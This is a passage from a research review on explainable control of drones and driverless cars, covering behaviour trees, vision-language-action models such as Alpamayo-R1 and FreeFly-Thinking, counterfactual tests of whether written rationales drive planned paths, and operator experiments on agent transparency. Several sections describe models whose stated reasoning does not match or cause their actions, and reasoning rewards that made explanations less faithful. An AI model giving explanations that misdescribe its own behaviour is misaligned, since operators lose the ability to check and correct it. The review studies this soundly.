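Another long-standing approach organises the program around concepts that people use to explain one another's behaviour. In a belief-desire-intention agent, beliefs are stored facts about the world, desires are tasks the agent could carry out, and intentions are the tasks it has committed to. The names come from the philosophy of human planning and serve here only as labels for data.

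*Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* (Mualla, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) sketches such a design for delivery drones. In its example, a drone has two parcels and 22 minutes of battery. One parcel is for a townhouse with no charger and the other is for a school with one, each 20 minutes away. The drone's intention is to deliver to the school. An operator can work out why, since the two minutes of battery left at the townhouse would not get the drone home.

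The operator has to supply that last step herself, because the snapshot contains the facts and the choice but not the rule that connected them. A full explanation would have to include the rule too. The facts can also be wrong. If the battery really had only 15 minutes left, the drone's stated reason would accurately reflect its program, but the drone would still come down short of the school.

One operator would supervise several drones, so Mualla and colleagues added an assistant program that collects the drones' explanations and passes on the most important ones. Their 2019 paper describes only a plan for a study, which would compare people who receive no explanations, all the explanations or a filtered selection.

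### Behaviour trees

Many robots now choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how one works. Several times a second, the program sends a signal called a tick from the top of the tree, and each part that receives it reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running.

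*A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) uses a survey drone as an example, with a battery that is good, low or critical and actions such as taking off, going to a waypoint and landing. A much simplified tree for such a drone could be a fallback with two branches:

- Sequence: check that the battery is critical, then land.
- Sequence: take off, go to the waypoint, then survey the area.

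While the battery is good, the check fails, so the first branch fails and the drone continues the survey. When the battery becomes critical, the check succeeds and the drone lands. The order of the branches sets the drone's priorities. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) uses this order to contain learned policies. Its tree always checks the safety branch first, so a learned policy in the mission branch can't override an emergency response. But the safety branch depends on an emergency signal, so it won't respond to a power line that a learned detector misses.

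People can also overlook faults in a tree they can read. A drone shouldn't take off again at every tick, so some trees contain parts that remember which step they have reached. *BehaVerify* (2026), a tool that checks trees mathematically, found a fault in one such drone tree. After the battery became low, the tree could miss the later change to critical and fail to land the drone. Storing the memory in an explicit shared record reduced the number of situations the drone could reach from about 4 million to about 65,000, which makes the tree easier to check. Large neural networks are much harder to verify, so ease of verification may be a bigger advantage of readable controllers than anything they offer an operator during a flight.

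Love and colleagues turn the tree into a causal model and search it to generate counterfactual explanations for operators. In one of their examples, a robot ended a memory exercise because it estimated the user's frustration at 0.8, and it would have repeated the exercise at 0.7 or below. For the survey drone, the explanation might be that it landed because the battery was critical and would have continued if the battery had been low. Other researchers have given the tree to a language model and asked it for explanations, but these may not match what the tree did. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found such explanations harder to understand and less trustworthy than those from fixed templates.

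### FreeFly-Thinking

Rules and decision trees need named inputs, which a camera image doesn't provide. Vision-language-action models handle images with a single large network that takes in pictures and written instructions and produces both text and movement commands. In *FreeFly-Thinking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for drones that follow spoken-style directions through a simulated city.

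The model receives the instruction, the current camera image, three earlier images and the drone's recent actions. It first writes a short rationale that covers the stage of the route, the visible landmarks and the plan. It then names an action, such as "turn left". Three special markers follow the text. A separate part of the network uses the internal values at those markers to calculate the next three waypoints, each with a position and a heading.

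The network produces the rationale before the action and the waypoints, so the rationale can influence both. But the action and the waypoints can also depend directly on the images and the instruction, in which case the rationale might make no difference.

A larger model wrote the example rationales in the training data to fit actions already known to be correct. The drone model therefore learned to write text that justifies an action, which gives some reason to doubt that it uses the text to choose one.

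Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 192 routes it hadn't been trained on, counting a flight as successful if it ended within 20 metres of the target.

| Version | Success using named actions | Success using waypoints | Average waypoint miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without rationales | 27.2% | 11.0% | 31.8 m |
| Trained with rationales | 27.6% | 13.1% | 28.0 m |
| After further reinforcement learning on the text | 30.4% | 9.6% | 35.1 m |

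Training with rationales improved the waypoints slightly, by about four successful flights out of 192. Zhou and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning directly improves the flying. But learning to write about landmarks may also have taught the network to recognise them better, which would help even if the waypoints never depended on the text. The last row is clearer evidence against a close link between the text and the waypoints. Reinforcement learning rewarded accurate descriptions and correct named actions, and updated only the language part of the network. The named actions improved while the waypoints got worse, so better text from this model does not indicate better flying. The researchers did not test whether editing a rationale changes the waypoints, so whether the rationale causes the flight path is still unknown.

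### Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA has built a similar model for driverless cars. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), one network writes a sentence or two linking something in the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing down for a stop sign. A second network, the action expert, then plans about six seconds of movement from the internal values the first produced while reading the scene and writing the text.

NVIDIA compared the reasoning model with a version trained on the same driving data to predict paths without reasoning. In difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path, against 0.994 metres without reasoning. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11 per cent of runs, against 17 per cent without reasoning. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, and the distance driven between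 incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed.

The company also measured how often the text matched the planned path. A program translated the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the decision in the text.

| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Text matches path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m |
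| Added reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m |
| Added rewards for good reasoning and for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the text improved but matched the car's path less often. A customer who judged the system by its explanations would have preferred this version, even though it described its own driving less accurately. Rewarding text that matched the path fixed most of this and also improved the driving. But a match does not show that the written reasoning caused the car's action. The image could cause the car to brake and separately cause the network to write "braking for the stop sign."

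### Editing the words and watching the path

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning causes its actions or merely agrees with them by changing the text while keeping the scene fixed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model plan a path from it. One edit changed "nudge left" around a truck to "nudge right" and moved the truck to the other side in the text.

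A network may react to any change of wording, so they also tried a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta=D(\text{edited},\text{original})-D(\text{paraphrased},\text{original})$$

*D* is the average distance between two planned paths. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table's last column comes from a separate check on unedited text and shows how often the car ended up on the side the text had named.

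| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

AutoVLA's text describes its driving well but explains it poorly. The car went the way the text stated 89 per cent of the time, and in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes. Yet reversing the decision in the text changed the path less than deleting the text did. The path seems to depend on there being some text in that position, but only slightly on what the text means. An operator could use the text to predict which way the car will go, but an engineer would learn little from it about why the car went that way.

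Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, has almost the opposite problem. Rewriting the decision moved its path by 0.64 metres, the most of any model, so the meaning of the text has some influence. But deleting the text had about the same effect as a harmless paraphrase, and the stated direction matched the path less than half the time. That may understate the agreement, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. A car that moved left around a truck and then followed a bend to the right could count as a contradiction.

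If someone edits a vehicle's written reasoning to read "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, the vehicle should still stop. Some resistance to false text therefore makes the vehicle safer, but it also means that the text is only part of the reason for what the vehicle does. A low score on these tests is evidence that the text explains the vehicle's actions poorly, but it does not show that the vehicle drives badly.

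Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object each model had named as its reason. The models' new explanations no longer mentioned that object, which suggests that they are based on what is in the image. In some cases, though, the explanation described a new manoeuvre while the planned path stayed much the same.

Other studies also suggest that a model's written reasoning has little connection to how it drives. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found only small differences in planning scores. Removing information about the car's motion and route hurt the scores far more. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what caused a car's behavior, and found almost no correlation between good answers and accurate paths. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory rationales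 in a single scene, and its path didn't change. Manalu and colleagues found an effect for the same model, but it was an average over hundreds of scenes, so the two results are compatible.

### What readable designs cost

Rudin used evidence from tabular data to dispute engineers' frequent assumption that a readable controller must perform worse. The vehicle studies do not show a general loss, but few test the question directly. Written reasoning slightly improved both FreeFly-Thinking and Alpamayo-R1. These gains show that training a network to write reasons can help it, but the text may not determine the path, so they do not show that a controller people can truly read performs as well as one they can't.

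Qin and Zhao's robot succeeded in 89 to 100 per cent of runs across its four settings after training on all of them, while the strongest of the three rivals in their final comparison managed 56 to 79 per cent. But the robot's actor is a neural network, and its training also used demonstrations and stored memories, so the result is little evidence of how well readable rules perform. Most of the studies of behaviour trees and belief-desire-intention agents don't compare performance with a neural network. There is no good evidence that a readable controller performs worse at choosing among named missions. Nobody in these studies has built a fully readable controller that flies from camera images, so no comparison is possible for that task.

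There is better evidence for the opposite effect, that training a model to drive damages its grasp of causes. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with general-purpose models that share the same underlying language model. The driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes. Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest loss, scoring 37 per cent against 71 per cent for its general-purpose counterpart. The losses were smallest where training had rewarded correct answers separately from driving.

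Writing out its reasoning slows a controller down. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to plan a path on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 29 without reasoning. It used almost all the extra time to write 40 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A car moving at 15 metres a second travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds, which is tolerable in most traffic.

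Drones carry much weaker computers. In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026), the fastest model took 0.032 seconds per token on a small onboard computer. At that rate, a 40-token rationale would take 1.28 seconds, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel about 19 metres in that time. The drones in *VLA-AN* (2025) keep moving by following the previous plan while the computer works on the next one. If the computer had to write a rationale before each plan, the drone would be following plans based on older images.

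*LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the delay by running a small drone model in two modes, a fast one that outputs short steering commands and a slower one that describes the scene and its hazards to an operator. This is sensible for supervision, since the operator couldn't read ten sentences a second. But the words no longer come before the action, so the narration can be useful as a report on the surroundings but can't be the reason for each command.

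Driving models are getting larger. NVIDIA's newest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, including 2 billion in the action expert. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it as an offline teacher for smaller models that can run in a car. A small model trained this way could learn to reproduce the teacher's stated reasons without learning to base its driving on them, so engineers would have to repeat the editing tests on the model that controls the vehicle.

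## Experiments with operators who manage several vehicles

Researchers can test whether a vehicle's written reasons affect its path by editing them, but to learn whether the reasons help the person who supervises the vehicle, they have to show people the reasons and measure what they do. In most such experiments with unmanned vehicles, a program recommends which vehicle to send on a mission, and the participant accepts the advice or picks the alternative. The display shows more of the program's reasoning to some participants than to others, or on some missions than on others. The researchers make the program wrong on a fixed share of missions so they can count how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, the two rates in the reliance formula.

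### The transparency model

Many of these experiments follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model was developed mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory and takes its structure from research on situation awareness. It divides the information a program shows its operator into three levels. Level 1 is the program's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is its predictions, such as the chance of success, and how uncertain they are. Experimenters often add the uncertainty as a separate step.

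The table adapts an example from a base-defence task that Bhaskara (2017) describes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department. Hawk is a drone and Panther is apparently a ground vehicle. The first row describes in words a plan that participants saw on a map.

| Display | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The plan | Send Hawk and Panther to search for the man |
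| Level 2 | The reasons | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians |
| Level 3 | The prediction | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should move quickly along the base road |
| Uncertainty | What could upset the plan | The search could take any length of time, and the plan assumes it will be short |

An operator who reads the last row can check the assumption against what she knows. For example, if a guard has just reported that the man is hiding in a warehouse, a short search is unlikely, and she may want different vehicles.

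Chen and colleagues thought operators don't always need all three levels. In an emergency, the plan and its predicted outcome might be enough. They expected extra information to increase workload, though less so if the display did some of the operator's calculations. They stressed that trust shouldn't always rise with transparency, because a display that shows a program to be unreliable should lower trust in it. Researchers in later experiments often still count higher trust ratings as a benefit.

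### Advice based on incomplete information

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program proposed a preferred plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. Participants received such messages before each mission, but only some were relevant.

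Bhaskara gives the rates of correct acceptance and rejection, from which the last column follows.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every preferred plan would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. Showing the program's reasoning improved both rates, while the uncertainty statements mainly helped people reject wrong advice. A typical statement was that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in ways the program couldn't predict. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and reported no more workload. They trusted the program's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone.

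This is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments, partly because of the task. The reasons on the display were always accurate, and the program made mistakes only because it lacked information that participants had in their messages. Participants could therefore compare the reasons with the messages and notice what was missing. The rejection rates are less precise than they look, because each person saw only three wrong plans per display.

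Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison in a base-defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. One display showed the vehicles and their proposed routes on a map, a second added the agent's reasoning, and a third added both its reasoning and its uncertainty. With the fuller displays, participants performed better and their trust was better calibrated. They took longer to respond but didn't report significantly more workload.

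According to Bhaskara, an earlier report by Stowers and others found that correct acceptances were most common with the display that included uncertainty, which also received the lowest usability ratings. The report didn't give full statistics, so this pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, a designer who relied on usability ratings would have rejected the display with which participants did best.

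### Checking the program's sums

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments with a program called the Recommender, which advises which of two vehicles to send to a search area. Which vehicle is better depends on their travel times, their fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The weights of these factors vary by mission, and hazards on a vehicle's path change its scores.

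Suppose that travel time has a weight of 80 per cent, a boat needs 42 minutes and a drone needs 30. A storm on the drone's path adds 14 minutes, so the drone needs 44 and the boat is the better choice. If the Recommender adds only 10 minutes for the storm, its total is 40 and it wrongly recommends the drone. The most basic display shows that time matters most but leaves the participant to do the sums. The fullest display has a graph that shows a storm symbol, the 10 added minutes and the total. The participant can compare those 10 minutes with the 14 shown on the map and reject the advice.

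On other missions the Recommender overlooks a hazard, and the hazard's symbol is missing from the graph. It also makes some mistakes that still leave the better vehicle ranked first, so participants can't just reject the advice whenever they find an error.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 missions each. The Recommender was reliable on 65 per cent of missions for about half the participants and on 90 per cent for the rest. Half of each group saw only the Recommender's final scores, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Accepting a right plan counted as correct only if they also got that judgment right.

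People who saw only the final scores accepted less of the correct advice from the less reliable adviser. Among people who also saw the calculations, there was no clear difference between the advisers, so the fuller display reduced underreliance. It also cut the average decision time from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and the average workload rating from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100.

The calculations did not help people reject wrong advice. Participants who saw them rejected 76 per cent of the less reliable adviser's wrong plans but only 65 per cent of the more reliable adviser's, even though the mistake was on the screen. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants checked the more reliable adviser less because it was usually right. They didn't track eye movements, though, so some participants may have looked at the graph and missed the error. The more reliable adviser gave inaccurate information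 on only 12 missions, and its plan was still right on some of those, so each participant had few chances to reject a wrong plan from it.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students with an automated adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with the most basic display and 100 with the fullest, and had up to 25 seconds for each mission. With the fullest display, the students decided about a second faster. Their average workload rating fell from 4.5 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale, and their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5. They accepted 91 per cent of right advice, up from 86 per cent, but rejected 73 per cent of wrong advice, almost the same as with the basic display.

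Those rates imply that the students' overall accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent with the basic display to 86.5 per cent with the fullest. In 20 earlier practice missions without the Recommender, the same students chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. Advice with the basic display therefore probably didn't make them more accurate, though it cut their time per mission from about 14 seconds to 11.7. The fullest display may have added three or four percentage points to their accuracy. Even that comparison favours the Recommender, because the students had more experience of the task by the time they used it.

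### Letting operators choose

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people study a detailed display more carefully when they have asked for it. They ran two experiments with an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time. On some missions the researchers fixed the display, and on others participants could choose the basic or the fullest version.

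Participants chose the fullest display on only 41 per cent of missions, although opening it took no extra time. In the first experiment they tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder. The researchers also warned them that mistakes on missions marked high-risk would cost them more of their bonus, but this made no clear difference to their choice. Participants' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose a display than when it was fixed, and in the first experiment having the choice increased their workload.

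The fixed displays produced weaker results than before. In the second experiment, the fullest display helped people tell right advice from wrong only in the last of three blocks, after they had done 100 missions. People may need a lot of practice before a detailed display helps them.

The table shows how results changed from the less detailed fixed display to the more detailed one.

| Experiment | Participants | Adviser's reliability | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Decision time |
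|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% to 94% | No clear change | 18.0 to 13.5 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | 75% | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.7 to 10.7 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first | 73 | 80% | 88% to 92% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second | 88 | 80% | Increased | No clear change | Decreased |

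In their 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of the group's experiments with this task. On average, the more detailed display led to faster, more accurate decisions, lower workload and higher trust. Accuracy improved because participants accepted more of the correct advice, but they didn't reject more of the wrong advice.

On average, operators didn't accept more wrong advice with the display, so it was not merely persuasive. It mostly reduced underreliance, so it would help operators who ignore a good planner more than crews who rely too much on automation, like the Patriot operators of 2003.

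### Confidence ratings

A program can also display how confident it is in each recommendation, which takes up little space and is quick to read. In a 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues told about half the students on each mission whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They explained in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the advice was right exactly that often.

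Students with the labels paid attention to them, as the next table shows, but did no better overall than students without them. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy if a student accepted everything | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 90% | 88% |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 60% | 82% |

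When the label was "somewhat confident", students took longer and rejected more advice. They caught more mistakes but also rejected more good plans, and they became no better at telling them apart. When the advice was weaker, their own judgment improved the results a great deal. On the highly confident missions, they did slightly worse than if they had accepted all the advice, as the reliance formula predicts for a very reliable adviser.

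The labels couldn't have helped much by themselves. Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is better than chance, so a student with no other information should accept it. A "somewhat confident" label helps only if it prompts her to check the plan and she finds the mistake.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on their aircraft. Its advice was right 89 per cent of the time when it displayed high confidence and 25 per cent when it displayed low confidence. Pilots could improve their results by doing the opposite of low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. If the two ratings had been equally common and there were only two options, pilots who accepted all the advice would have been right 57 per cent of the time, and those who reversed the low-confidence advice would have been right 82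 per cent of the time. Confidence information clearly helps here, but an engineer who knew that an aid was wrong three times in four under some conditions would do better to reverse or remove its advice under those conditions.

### Avoiding another ship

Confidence ratings also failed to help in a ship-steering task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, ran two online experiments in which psychology students steered a ship to avoid another ship. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, a program called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change. The student then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. The students had learned a simplified rule of the sea, to turn right and pass behind the other ship. Caskade sometimes recommended a left turn instead because it was safer or more efficient.

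In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade took this rule into account along with safety and efficiency. They followed 61 per cent of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier experiment with a version that ignored the rule. Knowing that the program had considered the rule may have made people more willing to break it. But the researchers had changed the program as well as the instructions, and they compared two separate groups of students, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the turns became safer, reporting an improvement in one passage and later stating that the data didn't confirm it.

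The second experiment tested the confidence ratings on 56 students, half of whom saw a percentage beside each recommendation. The ratings had almost no effect. Students who saw them followed 75 per cent of Caskade's turn recommendations, and the others followed 72 per cent. The two groups made about equally safe turns, and their trust in the program did not differ reliably.

The ratings themselves were part of the problem. They moved in the right direction but covered a much narrower range than Caskade's real reliability.

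| Encounter | Confidence shown | Caskade was right | Students complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

A student who took these percentages literally would have trusted the recommendations too little in easy encounters and too much in hard ones. The last column is an average over students with and without ratings. Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on the program more in hard encounters, but they complied less. The students may have learned from the score after each encounter that Caskade made more mistakes when the ships were on a nearly direct collision course. If so, the ships' positions already gave them much of the information in the ratings.

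When Caskade was wrong, students with ratings followed it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those without. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few people, the experiment can't rule out that the ratings made overreliance considerably worse.

### Why the results differ

Explanations had different effects on decision time across the experiments. With more information, participants were slower in the base-defence task, equally fast in Mercado and colleagues' task, and usually faster in the Australian task. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their icons and graphs were quicker to take in than the text in other experiments. How much work the extra information saves matters at least as much. The fullest Australian display calculated the effects of hazards, which participants had to work out themselves with the less detailed displays. The base-defence displays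 added statements to read without saving as much work. Participants in the Australian experiment may also have been faster partly because they checked less, since their decisions were fastest when the display was detailed and the adviser was usually right.

This makes it hard to say how much of the benefit found in Australia came from explanation. The fullest display shows the Recommender's reasons, but it also does calculations for the participants. A graph of correct scores with no recommendation might have helped them just as much.

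Uncertainty information seems to help when it directs the operator to something she can check. If she reads "Fog may slow this vehicle", she can look at the weather or choose a vehicle that fog doesn't affect, but she can't tell from an overall rating such as "68 per cent confident" what to check. This difference could explain why operators were much better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw uncertainty statements in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but not when they saw overall ratings in the others. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here compared the two in the same task.

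Even specific information can cancel the benefit of an explanation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied people who guided a convoy of crewed and unmanned vehicles, answered messages and watched for threats while a program suggested changes of route. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted wrong advice less often when the program gave a reason, such as dense fog on the route, but that this improvement disappeared when it also gave the age of the report. An operator may not know what to do with the fact that a fog report is an hour old, even though showing the age of data seemed a sensible precaution after the mistaken strike on an Iranian school. She would probably find it more useful to know whether the fog is likely to have cleared.

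The results differed most on whether transparency helped participants reject wrong advice. It did in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but it made no difference in the 2024 Australian experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which participants became worse at rejecting wrong advice. Mercado and colleagues' participants had more room to improve, since they rejected only 55 per cent of wrong plans with the basic display, against 72 per cent in the Australian experiment. Their adviser was also wrong more often, which gave them more reason to look for mistakes. They could find a mistake by noticing a missing consideration, whereas the Australian students had to compare small numbers on a graph with small numbers on a map.

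Trust ratings are difficult to compare because transparency can raise or lower them. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 college students monitored a simulated ground robot. Trust rose during the session only among those who saw the robot's status and reasoning but not its predictions and uncertainty. The groups understood the situation about equally well. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two further experiments in which trust increased with transparency, but adding uncertainty did not increase it further. Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, found higher trust only with the display that included uncertainty.

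The adviser's reliability usually affects trust more than the display does. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, raising reliability from 65 to 90 per cent increased trust from 2.3 to 3.1 out of 5, but displaying the adviser's calculations had no clear effect. In the ship experiments, differences in trust accounted for only 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

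### How far the results carry over

Most of the participants were students who had learned the task that day. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies with experts in fields such as ship navigation and nuclear power, which have generally also found that transparency improves performance. But experts often supervise a system and step in when necessary, instead of judging one proposal after another. The students also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, so they could quickly work out how reliable it was. An operator who sends a drone to search a valley may never find out whether another drone would have done better.

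The advisers were wrong on between 10 and 41 per cent of missions or encounters of a given type, apart from the easy encounters at sea. In an experiment that lasts two or three hours, mistakes must be frequent for researchers to measure how people respond to them. A planner that fails once in a thousand missions would give its operator very little practice at spotting errors, and Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest that the operator would check it less. The stakes were also low, since the most an Australian student could lose was a bonus of about 30 Australian dollars.

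The most important difference from a learned controller is that the displayed reasons were true by design. The advisers usually followed a script. When the Recommender overlooked a storm, the researchers left that storm out of the graph, so a careful participant could always find the mistake. An unfaithful post-hoc explanation might include a storm that the network had ignored, and someone who checked it would find nothing wrong.

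A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With the fullest display, the students in the 2024 experiment accepted 91 per cent of right advice and rejected 73 per cent of wrong advice. Suppose that the explanation hid half of the adviser's mistakes, and that the students rejected only 40 per cent of the plans with hidden mistakes. Their overall rejection rate would fall to 56.5 per cent, and their accuracy would be

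$$0.75\times0.91+0.25\times0.565\approx0.82$$

That is no better than they did with the basic display. The 40 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that an explanation doesn't have to be wrong very often to cancel the whole advantage found in this experiment.

Participants also had less to do than an operator managing several vehicles in the field. In the Australian task, they chose between two vehicles and moved on to the next mission without watching the one they had sent. They had 24 to 60 seconds for each choice, while an operator in the field might have to choose during a radio call and with another drone low on battery. The same laboratory has tested some of these pressures separately. Tatasciore and colleagues reported that more transparent displays did not offset the harm that extra tasks and severe time pressure did to people's decisions.

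## Experiments with explanations of what an agent did

The advisers in the transparency experiments mostly followed scripts, so the reasons on the screen matched what the program had done. Other researchers show people an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, along with an explanation of its behaviour. They then test whether people can predict its next action, describe how it works or tell when to rely on it. DARPA's explainable AI programme funded two of the most informative series of these experiments, both using computer games instead of vehicles.

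### Predicting an agent's next move

Researchers at Oregon State University built a simple game in which a learned agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses which quarter of the map to attack. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how 124 people predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, seeing what it did after each prediction. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split the expected reward into named parts, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation. At the end, everyone wrote how they thought the agent made its decisions.

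Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's choices more than the saliency maps did, but every group did well on some decisions and badly on others. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. A supervisor who reads a series of explanations may therefore learn an agent's general behavior but still fail to predict its next move.

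The team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its game. They built a new agent that learns to predict how a battle in the strategy game StarCraft 2 will develop and searches ahead before it acts. Its explanation is a tree showing the actions it considered and the situation it expected after each. Eleven students saw this tree, while eleven others saw the same display for an agent that couldn't look ahead, so their tree had only one step.

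Students with the full tree made 48 remarks that used the explanation to comment on the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the others. Longer trees give people more to talk about, and the count doesn't show how many remarks were right. Still, an operator can check the agent's predictions against what happens, as one student did in noticing that it had wrongly predicted the enemy's units. A drone operator could compare a planned path with the actual one.

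Dodge and colleagues got their clearest result from changing how people used the explanations. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what should have happened, what did happen and why. In their version, people predict the agent's next few moves, watch them, study the explanation and suggest improvements. Experienced players who followed this procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, against 6.3 for players who had the same explanations but didn't follow the procedure. The players who followed it also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference.

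The experiment shows that a test team can learn much more from the same explanations by working through them methodically. Because both groups had explanations, it doesn't show whether explanations reveal flaws that people would miss by watching replays.

### An agent with nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics, another contractor in the programme, found that some agents can't be explained in the way people expect. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* describes an agent that Druce and colleagues trained to play the maze game Amidar. It usually finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on".

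In one experiment, the researchers' explanation software produced no sensible answers. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent. They removed some or all of the enemies, moved the player to other parts of the maze and marked some paths as already visited. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when no enemies were left. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met.

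More varied training reduces this problem. In another game, CoinRun, the team trained two learning algorithms on 10,000 versions of the environment. One then handled 90 per cent of new versions and the other 80 per cent.

The failed explanations pointed to a defect that the agent's good scores had hidden, but the team confirmed it by testing the agent under changed conditions. A drone could similarly fly a test course well by memorising it. An explanation that it turned "to avoid the crane" would then be false, even if it always turned beside the crane.

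### False mental models

Druce and colleagues studied how explanations change a person's mental model, which is their idea of how a system works. Participants in a StarCraft task defended a base with two groups of five soldiers, and could command both groups or hand one to a learned agent. The researchers had planted faults in the agent. For example, it might stop fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of soldiers was odd. The agent performed poorly in about a third of the attacks, so players could gain by learning when to use it.

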